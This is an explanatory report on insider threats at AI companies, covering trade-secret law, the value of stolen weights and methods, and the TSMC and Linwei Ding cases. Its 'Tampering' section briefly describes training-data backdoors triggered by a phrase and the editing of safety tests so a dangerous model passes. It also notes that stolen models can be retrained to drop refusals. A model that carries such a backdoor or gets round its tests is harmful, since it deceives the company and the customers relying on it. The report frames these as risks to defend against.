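# Insider threats at AI companies and how they are investigated

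## What is insider risk, and what can an insider at an AI company take?

Insider risk is the chance that someone whom an organisation has trusted with access will harm it, on purpose or not. An insider doesn't have to get past a company's doors, passwords and network defences as an outsider would, because the company has already issued them a badge, a laptop and an account. This access also makes the harm hard to spot, since an engineer who copies a folder to steal it types the same commands as a colleague who copies it for work. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security firm Hoxhunt, compared the task to finding a needle in a box of needles rather than in a haystack.

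### Definitions

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, caretakers and repair staff. It also includes people who have left, such as a researcher who quit last month but still knows how the company trains its models.

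CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguishes insider threat from insider risk. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines insider threat as the potential that someone with present or past access will use it, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that could harm the organisation. Insider risk is the likelihood of that happening combined with how bad it would be. In everyday speech, people use the two terms interchangeably and also call a person an "insider threat". It is least confusing to use "insider risk" for the chance of harm and "insider threat" for a particular insider, or kind of insider, who could cause it.

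Some official definitions of insider risk suit governments better than companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines it as the risk of harm to the security of the United States, but a company also has to worry about many lesser harms, such as a rival learning its prices.

All of these definitions are about people, but companies now also give AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) standing permissions much like an employee's. A specialist quoted by SecureWorld warned that badly governed agents can expose data without anyone intending it. Calling this "insider risk" is mostly a choice of terminology, because he recommends measures that companies already apply to staff, such as giving each account only the access it needs.

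### Kinds of insider

CISA divides insider threats into intentional and unintentional ones, and splits the unintentional ones into negligence and accident. It also lists collusive threats, where an insider works with an outsider, and third-party threats, which come from contractors and vendors. These additions fit poorly with a classification based on intent. For example, "third-party" describes who employs the person, and a contractor, like an employee, can be careless or malicious.

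It is clearer to ask separately what the insider's state of mind was and who stood to gain. Malicious insiders act deliberately, knowing that the company would object. Pressured insiders also know this, but act under a threat. Deceived insiders have been tricked, and careless insiders have ignored a rule or made a mistake. The beneficiary may be a state, a competitor, the insider, the public or nobody. The examples in this table are invented.

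| State of mind | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | A state | A researcher copies a model for an intelligence service that pays her. |
| Malicious | A competitor | An engineer downloads training code the week before he joins a rival. |
| Malicious | The insider | An analyst buys shares in a supplier before the company announces a large order. |
| Malicious | The public | A tester gives a newspaper internal safety results that she thinks people should see. |
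| Malicious | Nobody | An administrator under notice deletes months of saved training work out of spite. |
| Pressured | A state | An engineer gives up a password after officials threaten his parents abroad. |
| Deceived | A competitor | A scientist explains an unpublished method to a "recruiter" who works for a rival. |
| Careless | Nobody | A contractor leaves a laptop on a train and no one ever opens it. |

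The security industry's term "malicious" fits the tester poorly. CISA describes intentional threats as acts done for personal benefit or out of a grievance, and she has neither motive. Companies and their critics disagree about how to treat people like her, which is a good reason to consider who gains separately from intent.

A person can also move from one category to another within a single case. A scientist who is deceived into answering a stranger's harmless questions for a fee may later be pressured to continue, because the stranger can threaten to expose him. Deception may also be getting easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency's latest guidance adds material on AI used to manipulate or deceive.

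Nobody knows with much precision how common each kind of insider incident is. CERT's researchers work from a collection of more than 3,000 incidents, which they group into theft of intellectual property, sabotage of computer systems, fraud, misuse of access, unintentional incidents, espionage and workplace violence. Every case ended in a conviction or a finding of civil liability, so the collection omits thefts that nobody noticed or that a company settled quietly. It probably also underrepresents careless insiders, who seldom end up in court. A 2017 survey cited by Gardner and colleagues attributed 20% of electronic crime to known or suspected insiders, but it is old and covers organisations in general, not AI companies specifically.

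### What an insider could take

The asset that draws the most attention is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. A company that serves a model over the internet can log requests, refuse some of them and close abusers' accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The thief can also train the copy further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the owner cannot recall it. The copy does lose value as better models appear.

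Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. A thief needs chips and data to use them, so they are most valuable to a rival laboratory or a state that already has both. They let the thief build the next model as well as match the current one. They are also easy to take, because a finding such as "this change to the training recipe halves the cost" fits in one sentence, which an insider can remember without copying a file.

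Source code, the human-readable instructions behind the company's software, contains much of the company's method and saves a competitor months of engineering. It can also show an outside attacker where the weak points are. Chip and data-centre designs let a competitor copy the hardware and the techniques for making thousands of processors work together. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the files in his case allegedly included details of specialised hardware and of the software used to train and run AI models.

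Plans for products and deals are useful to outsiders immediately but soon go out of date. A rival can use them to time a launch or outbid the company for a supplier, and a foreign government can learn what the company is discussing with its own government. Much of this information is only spoken, so a check of which files had left the network would not show that someone had taken it. 24 Kanal's *В офісі OpenAI знайшли пристрій для підслуховування розмов керівництва* reports that, according to a criminal complaint about a recorder hidden in an OpenAI conference room, people there often discussed research, coming products, dealings with government and commercial partnerships.

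Stealing customer data mostly harms people outside the company. Users tell chatbots about their medical worries and legal troubles, and share their employers' confidential documents with them. A thief could use these records for blackmail or fraud, or steal them specifically to spy on a particular customer.

A thief may not need the whole of any of these. A patent attorney writing in the National Law Review argues that AI tools can now infer the missing parts of a program from stolen fragments, which weakens the old safeguard of letting no single employee know everything. This is plausible, especially for ordinary software, but the article supports it only with clients' suspicions and a hypothetical case, and documents no actual reconstruction. The argument also does not extend to model weights, because no one can work out the rest of a model's weights from a random portion of them.

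### Tampering

An insider can also do harm without removing anything. CISA lists sabotage separately from theft and gives the example of deleting code to stop normal operations. At an AI company, sabotage that is harder to notice is probably worse. Someone who can edit training data could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then write insecure code or leak information it was given. Someone who can edit a safety test could make a dangerous model pass. Theft leaves the original unchanged, and the company mainly loses control over it. After tampering, the company may keep selling the altered model to customers who rely on it, and neither the company nor its customers have an obvious reason to look for a fault. Controls designed to detect large data transfers would miss the tampering.

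### What US law requires

American cases against insiders rest on four provisions: two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act, a civil claim that Congress created in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and a ban on intercepting conversations. The first three all depend on the existence of a trade secret. The U.S. Code (2021) lets almost any technical or business information qualify, methods and program code included, in whatever form someone keeps it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries from the federal appeals court that covers California, breaks the test into three parts:

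- The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Weights on a company's restricted servers should easily meet the test for a trade secret, while weights that a company publishes for anyone to download fail its first part. Training methods are harder to classify because so much of the field's knowledge circulates in papers and conversation, but a novel combination of public facts can still be a trade secret. Facts that an employee has only memorised can also be trade secrets, but the employee's own skills and talents cannot, and the Ninth Circuit adds that employees are free to leave and use them elsewhere. A researcher who moves between laboratories therefore brings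 both skills she is free to use and knowledge that may be a trade secret.

"Reasonable measures" need not be perfect. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) collects rulings in which courts accepted confidentiality agreements, need-to-know access and guarded entrances, and one in which a court said that a company need not withhold information from its own staff about machines they work with. But the attorney in the National Law Review warns that a company that does nothing to stop employees from pasting secrets into public AI tools may lose trade-secret status for whatever they paste.

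The elements of the two crimes come from the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* and *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*.

| Provision | What the prosecutor or claimant must prove | What an individual faces |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (§ 1831) | The defendant knowingly took, copied, altered, destroyed or received a trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent | Up to 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million, or twice the gain or loss |
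| Trade secret theft (§ 1832) | The defendant knowingly did one of the same acts, meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer injury; the secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | Up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or twice the gain or loss |
| Civil misappropriation (§ 1836) | The claimant owns or licenses a trade secret with the same link to commerce, and the defendant acquired it by means that he knew or should have known were improper, or wrongfully disclosed or used it | Court orders and damages, which a judge may double for wilful and malicious conduct |
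| Interception (§ 2511) | The defendant intentionally intercepted a wire, oral or electronic communication, or tried to | Up to 5 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 |

Economic espionage and trade secret theft differ mainly in who benefits. In economic espionage, the benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as financial, and prosecutors need not show intent to hurt the owner, but the beneficiary must have a substantial tie to a foreign state. Selling secrets to a private foreign company that no government controls is trade secret theft under § 1832. Prosecutors also need approval from senior Justice Department officials before they charge economic espionage, but no longer need it for charges under § 1832.

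In 2012 an appeals court read the commerce requirement in § 1832 as covering only secrets tied to a product that the owner sold or meant to sell. Congress then widened the wording to include products and services "used in" commerce. This change looks important for AI companies, because much of their most valuable software trains models inside the company and is never sold.

Courts disagree about how much a defendant must have known. The Justice Department holds that knowing the information belonged to someone else is enough, and a federal appeals court took a similar position in 2023. Some judges have also required that the defendant knew the information had the general attributes of a trade secret. On a charge of attempt or conspiracy, the prosecutor does not have to prove that a trade secret existed, only that the defendant reasonably believed one did. The maximum penalties are the same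 as for a completed theft. Under either section, it does not matter whether the beneficiary gained anything.

These elements do not cover every kind of insider. Careless insiders commit neither crime because they do not act knowingly, and the same is usually true of insiders who have been thoroughly deceived. Section 1832 covers destroying a trade secret, but the Congressional Research Service quotes Justice Department guidance that nobody can be prosecuted under it unless they intended someone to gain economically. That requirement excludes both the spiteful administrator and the tester who goes to a newspaper. Prosecutors may still be able to charge either of them under another statute, such as the one on computer fraud.

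A civil suit has no such requirement. Disclosing a secret in breach of a duty of confidence is enough, though confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or lawyers are immune. The company must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. In urgent cases, such as when the defendant is about to flee the country, a judge can order the material seized before the defendant learns of the suit, but must hold a hearing within seven days. A judge cannot bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows.

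The interception ban works differently because it protects a conversation regardless of its content. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) covers anyone who intentionally intercepts a communication or tries to, subject to listed exceptions. A further clause, quoted in *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications*, covers using a device to capture speech in specified circumstances, such as when the device transmits by radio. MyJoyOnline's *Saudi man charged with planting 'sophisticated' recording device in OpenAI office* reports that prosecutors have charged the former OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan with using or trying to use such a device. To prove that charge, they don't need to show that anyone in the room disclosed a trade secret, or that a foreign government or a competitor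 was waiting for the recording.

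## How does the risk differ from that at other technology companies?

The Economic Espionage Act applies to an AI company's secrets in the same way as to a drug formula or a chip design, but some security specialists think AI companies have a worse insider problem than other technology firms. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that experts predict AI developers could become bigger targets than chip makers and biotechnology firms. The usual reasons, some stronger than others, are that AI secrets are easier to steal and use, and that the people who know them are newer to the company, more likely to change jobs and more used to sharing what they know.

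The table compares a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models) with three other kinds of company. The entries are generalisations, and those on staff access are the roughest, because companies rarely disclose who has access to what.

| | Frontier AI developer | Chip maker | Drug company | Consumer software firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main secret | Model weights (very large files) and training methods (often short) | A manufacturing process with a great many steps and settings | Unpatented compounds, trial data and production methods | Source code, user data and product plans |
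| What a thief still needs | For weights, chips and engineers to run the model; for methods, training data and many more chips | A factory, specialised tools and experienced engineers | Laboratories, clinical trials, official approval and a plant | Servers, users and a brand they trust |
| Staff who can reach it | Weights: few, if the company restricts them; methods: much of the research staff | Many, but most know only their own steps | Mainly the project team | Often most of the engineers |
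| How fast it loses value | Methods: months to a year or so; weights: as better models appear, except for misuse | Years | Years | Plans: at launch; code: over a few years |

### Using a stolen secret

Andrew Grotto, a cybersecurity official in the Obama and Trump White Houses, told Axios that someone who steals from a chip maker still needs the resources to build the hardware. He argued that AI innovations are code, so a thief can reuse them quickly.

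Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the expense of developing the model. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the US think tank RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that one estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. Running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words). A thief might also have to find out the model's exact architecture and would need some machine-learning skill, but Nevo considered these small obstacles compared with producing the weights.

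The hardware a thief needs depends on what the stolen model is for. A criminal group that wants help writing malicious software needs only enough chips for its own use, and may be able to rent them. A company that wants to sell the model to millions of customers needs data centres. China, the country that US officials worry about most, is short of them. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to *Publications*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

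A thief needs more hardware to use stolen methods than stolen weights, because the methods still have to be used to train a model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to separate the effect of training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) from the effects of release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, so a thief with good methods but few chips would not reach the frontier. Across all the models, differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation in performance. These differences mattered much more for small models, where some developers got up to 61 times more out of the same compute than others. But this "secret sauce" includes good data and skilled engineering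 as well as methods, and an insider can't steal the skill of a whole engineering team.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that copying methods could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, during which the rival would keep improving. In this respect a training method is like a manufacturing process, which is worth most to a company that already has a factory. Grotto's contrast is still useful, though. A newcomer can rent AI chips but can't rent a factory to try out a stolen process, so more people could make some use of stolen AI work.

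### What is an early look at a method worth?

Suppose a training run costs $900 million with today's methods, and the compute needed for the same result falls to a third each year as methods improve. The run would cost $300 million with next year's methods, so a rival that learned them a year early would save $600 million. More generally, if a run costs C and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a rival that gets the methods t years early saves C × (1 − 1/rᵗ).

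Threefold a year is a cautious rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists two studies that found about that rate, one that found sixfold and one with a median of sixteenfold. All four estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% range for one of the threefold estimates runs from 1.5 to 64. The essay's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

Other sources spread almost as widely:

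- Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold improvement across the field between early 2023 and late 2024, which works out at between three- and fourfold a year.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a figure of about fourfold in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at threefold, but from the price of running models rather than training them.
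- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the least compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Its figure of 60 depends on subjective weights that the author gave to different levels.

This is what the rival saves on the $900 million run at different rates:

| Improvement per year | 12 months early | 8 months early | 4 months early |
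|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $450 million | $333 million | $186 million |
| 3-fold | $600 million | $467 million | $276 million |
| 10-fold | $810 million | $706 million | $482 million |
| 50-fold | $882 million | $834 million | $656 million |

The disagreement about the rate has a limited effect because the rival can't save more than the run costs. A year's lead is only about twice as valuable at a fiftyfold rate as at a twofold rate. The length of the lead matters just as much. If the rival would have found the methods itself within a year, and waits eight months after the theft before training, it has only four months' advantage left, worth $276 million at the threefold rate.

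A year's lead is probably an overestimate. Epoch AI compared capability scores and found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples of fast imitation despite limited public information. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. Once one company shows that something works, others know it is worth the effort.

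But these lags may understate how long a method stays secret, because a follower can match a model's abilities without learning how its developer trained it, for example by training on the model's answers. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including other AI companies training on its models' answers.

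The worked example also treats a year of progress as one secret, when it is really many, and an insider may know only a few of them. Amodei said that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and fit in a few lines of code. He gave no example and was asking for government help against espionage at the time. The claim is still plausible, because a method that cut the compute for a $900 million run by a ninth would save $100 million.

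Two of Epoch AI's findings suggest that a stolen method might be worth less than the table implies. Much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which the rival would still have to buy or make. Some methods also help more as training uses more compute, so a rival that trains smaller models than the victim would gain less from them. In one set of small experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute.

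However, the example counts only the final training run, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. According to Epoch AI's list of publications, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although this includes the cost of serving customers. Many ideas look good in small tests but fail at full scale, and finding out which ones fail is expensive. A list of failed ideas could therefore be worth more to a rival with a large research programme than any single successful method.

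Stolen model weights lose value differently from other technology companies' secrets. Nevo said that the release of a newer model makes the theft matter less if the worry is which country or company is ahead, although the thief might still be years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A newer model makes much less difference if the worry is misuse, because a stolen model that can help someone do something terrible is still just as dangerous when its owner releases a better one a few months later.

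### Staff and research culture

A chemist can steal the structure of a promising drug by memorising it, just as an AI researcher can steal a training method. But whoever steals the structure faces years of trials, and the drug company can patent the compound and sue anyone who sells it. An AI company can start testing a stolen training method within days, inside its own data centre, where the original owner is unlikely to find out.

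It is also hard to limit who knows a method. A company can restrict its weights to a few accounts, and their size makes them slow to copy unnoticed. But a training method is only useful if the people building the model know about it, and researchers who don't hear about one another's failures will spend money repeating them. Some of this knowledge is written on whiteboards, which OpenAI tells staff to wipe when they finish in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers as one way methods spread between companies. A chip maker can more easily give each engineer only one part of the process, but drug research and ordinary software development also depend on people talking freely.

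Nevo used a calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. This assumes that each person decides independently, and the 98% is a guess at a manager's confidence, not a measured rate of theft. The result depends heavily on the assumed level of confidence, but adding people always lowers the chance of no leak. At 99.9% confidence, that chance is 95% with 50 people and 37% with 1,000.

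The leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees, according to Mint. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, asked whether their ability to manage insider risk is keeping pace. It's a fair question, but his company sells software for detecting insider risk, and he offered no evidence that fast-growing firms suffer more thefts. The Linwei Ding case suggests otherwise, because Ding worked at Google, which Axios says had invested in counter-espionage for years. Smaller companies may be less prepared. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios in 2024 that some he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all".

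The amount at stake per employee is easier to document. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. The company's commercial value therefore depends on relatively few people, any of whom an outsider might try to bribe or deceive, though the figure doesn't measure what any one of them could steal.

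AI researchers also change employers often, and companies have gone to court over what some of them took. This mobility increases the risk of leaks, but it also lets rivals gain expertise legally by hiring the people who have it. Theft is more attractive to a company or state that can't recruit them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

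Strong views about the technology can also lead employees to leave or to leak information. AI companies may be unusual in how many of their staff think the product itself could be dangerous, a motive few chip engineers have. Amodei said that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leadership wasn't taking the safe development of AI seriously enough. They then started a competitor, and a move like this can spread expertise without any theft. Nevo worried that a spy could exploit such beliefs by persuading an employee that a leak would make AI more open or slow its development. Intelligence agencies are familiar with this problem. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who opposed American policy in Central America, passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001.

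### The semiconductor precedent

One view is that AI companies now face the same insider threats that chip makers and defence organisations have dealt with for decades. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told Axios in 2024 that he expected the next five years in AI to resemble the previous five in semiconductors.

A recent case in Taiwan supports him. In August 2025, prosecutors arrested six people over the alleged theft of secrets from TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker (Fortune, 2025). The secrets concerned TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre chipmaking process. The main defendant, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. Prosecutors alleged that he wanted to help his new employer win more orders from TSMC, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Taiwan court hands out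 jail terms of up to 10 years*.

On 27 April 2026, a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under Taiwan's National Security Act and Trade Secrets Act, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip* (2026). Three other TSMC engineers received two to six years. The court also gave a Tokyo Electron employee a suspended sentence and fined the company NT$150 million (US$4.8 million) for inadequate supervision. Taiwan News reports that the court suspended enforcement of the fine for three years. Tokyo Electron maintained that no confidential data had leaked, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* (2026).

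Newswav's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* reports that the judge believed Chen had used his relationships with former colleagues to get the secrets, and that the court found he photographed and copied material and passed it on. An AI researcher could use the same simple methods after changing jobs. The case also weakens Grotto's contrast between chips and code. Tokyo Electron didn't need a chip factory to benefit, because the court found that the material was meant to help it improve its own technology and its bids to TSMC. A chip secret can be useful almost immediately to a supplier that already works with the process.

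The precedent is less reassuring about protection. Taiwan prosecuted the case as a breach of national security, and the ten-year sentence equals the US maximum for a single count of trade secret theft. Defence organisations can also require employees to hold a government security clearance and keep secret work on isolated networks. AI companies recruit many foreign nationals, and most of their research is not classified. An AI company that wants defence-style restrictions has to persuade its researchers to accept them while competing for those researchers with companies that may impose fewer.

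## What do the criminal cases against AI company employees show?

The closest American counterpart to the TSMC case is *United States v. Linwei Ding*. Ding, a former Google engineer, copied files for almost a year and stood trial in January 2026 for stealing confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of recording conversations, but his case has not yet gone to trial. No finding that either man helped a foreign state currently stands.

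### Ding's access and what he copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. This software divides the work of training a large model among thousands of chips. Ding worked mainly on the software for graphics processors (GPUs), which Google buys from another company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google restricted its most sensitive documents about these systems to employees whose jobs related to them, so the restriction did not exclude Ding.

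Prosecutors said in the indictment that Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. He uploaded more than 1,000 files in all, in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection. The jury later found him guilty of every theft charged in the indictment.

Other sources give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages for everything the government said he transferred. According to The Wire China's trial coverage, prosecutors claimed only 105 of these documents as trade secrets, and 2,425 pages contained alleged secrets. That page count is consistent with the "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google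 Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories, which covered Google's own AI chip (the TPU), the machines built around TPUs and GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips act as one computer, and a custom network card. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia. None of the seven categories covers model weights or training methods. What Ding took is closer to what the TSMC engineers took than to model weights, the theft that security specialists worry about most. His case provides little evidence about how well companies protect weights.

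### The two companies in China

Ding had been looking for work in China well before the first upload. According to The Wire China, he and a recruiter began exchanging messages in August 2020, which led to introductions to six companies, none of which hired him. One thought his experience was too closely tied to Google's in-house systems. In April 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up, and the two men spoke in May, the month of the first upload. Emails that Rongshu's chief executive sent from 13 June show that he had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares.

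In August the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about an internal Google library, and then asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that after a person leaves a job, the rules apply to documents but not to knowledge. This is only partly correct, because the law also protects memorised secrets. The message also suggests that Ding knew Google restricted the documents by then, three months after he had started copying them.

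Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he and the chairman began planning a supercomputer that could train large language models. Several large investors turned them down, and The Wire China reports that he resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023. By 30 May he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. Prosecutors told the jury that the application included a made-up reference from a Google vice-president whom Ding had never met.

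Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023. A company document he circulated five days later referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He still worked at Google and, according to prosecutors, had not told Google about either company.

### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on or about 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files, this time from China to a second personal account. The Wire China puts the number at 66. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

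An investigator interviewed Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted anything confidential, and the investigator closed the case. Ding had not mentioned the earlier uploads or his two companies.

Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. The U.S. Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would put the download after he signed the statement.

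Ding was caught because someone outside Google, whose identity isn't public, told the company about his presentation in Beijing on or about 29 December. Google suspended his access, searched his network activity logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Footage from a building entrance showed that an intern had helped him appear to be at the office while he was in China. She testified that he hadn't told her he was going there to raise money. Google collected his laptop and phone on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

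Google therefore discovered the main theft about 19 months after the first upload. The uploads covered by the charges had stopped nearly eight months before the tip arrived.

The U.S. Department of Justice says Google used software to monitor transfers out of its network, logged employees' activity, automatically limited access from China, and had a system meant to raise an alert when an employee's badge and login were used in different places. That alert should have caught the employee's deception about his whereabouts, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former U.S. defence intelligence official, told the magazine that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific".

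Google's security staff gave the jury a more sympathetic explanation. Software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded about two billion during the 346 days over which Ding was uploading. If each of his 1,255 documents counted as one event, his uploads made up about one event in every 1.7 million. A member of the security team also testified that Ding's method of copying the material removed information the monitoring software relied on.

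This is a reasonable excuse for missing the uploads in 2022, but a weaker one for closing the case in December 2023. By then Google had a specific suspicion about Ding, and the logs that exposed him three weeks later already existed. Google would probably have found the uploads if it had searched his upload history before the interview.

### The defence and the verdict

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, announced in March 2024 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 they expanded the case to 14 counts, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets.

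Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage counts dismissed because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the statute does not require a government's involvement despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. But he had doubts about why prosecutors had brought the case. Law360's *USA v. Ding* quotes him at a hearing in April 2025 as saying that he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought it if it had involved a different country.

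Judge Chhabria also kept the jury from hearing what Ding told the FBI on the day of the search, which was that he took the notes only for his career and had not tried to sell anything. Agents had told Ding he was not under arrest, but they had arrived with a battering ram, handcuffed him at gunpoint and taken him to a police car. Chhabria ruled that Ding could not reasonably have thought he was free to leave, and the agents had not read him his rights.

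At trial, Ding's lawyers similarly argued that he was a habitual note-taker who had copied the material to remember what he had worked on. They said he was preparing a start-up before leaving his employer, as is common in Silicon Valley, and that being a bad employee is not a crime. They also disputed that the documents were trade secrets, and asked the jury to judge each of the 105 separately. Their expert thought it very implausible that anyone could use the documents to replicate even parts of Google's system.

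The defence's best point was probably that the prosecution offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or that he had opened his notes after uploading them. However, a person can be guilty of stealing trade secrets without succeeding in using them, and Ding had told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after less than three hours of deliberation.

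### Why the espionage convictions failed

For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit China's government or a body it controlled. Almost all their evidence for this came from the autumn of 2023, when Ding met with a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai about investment and listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry's think tank as prospective customers. He also applied to a government talent programme, saying his product would help give China computing infrastructure of an international standard.

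The theft they charged was the copying between May 2022 and April 2023. Chhabria told them at a hearing in June 2026 that it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. The government gave two answers:

- A jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the beginning and later carried the plan out.
- The download to his own computer in December 2023, when the state links were clear, was part of the same continuing crime.

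The judge doubted the first answer and had two objections to the second. A theft completed in April could not easily be the same crime as a download in December, and prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The judge thought the evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

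The acquittal means only that the evidence couldn't prove that Ding intended to help the Chinese state, or knew that he would, when he took the files. It doesn't rule out that he was interested in helping it. A prosecution based on the December download might have had a better chance, but it would still have had to show that selling services to state customers was the kind of benefit the law covers.

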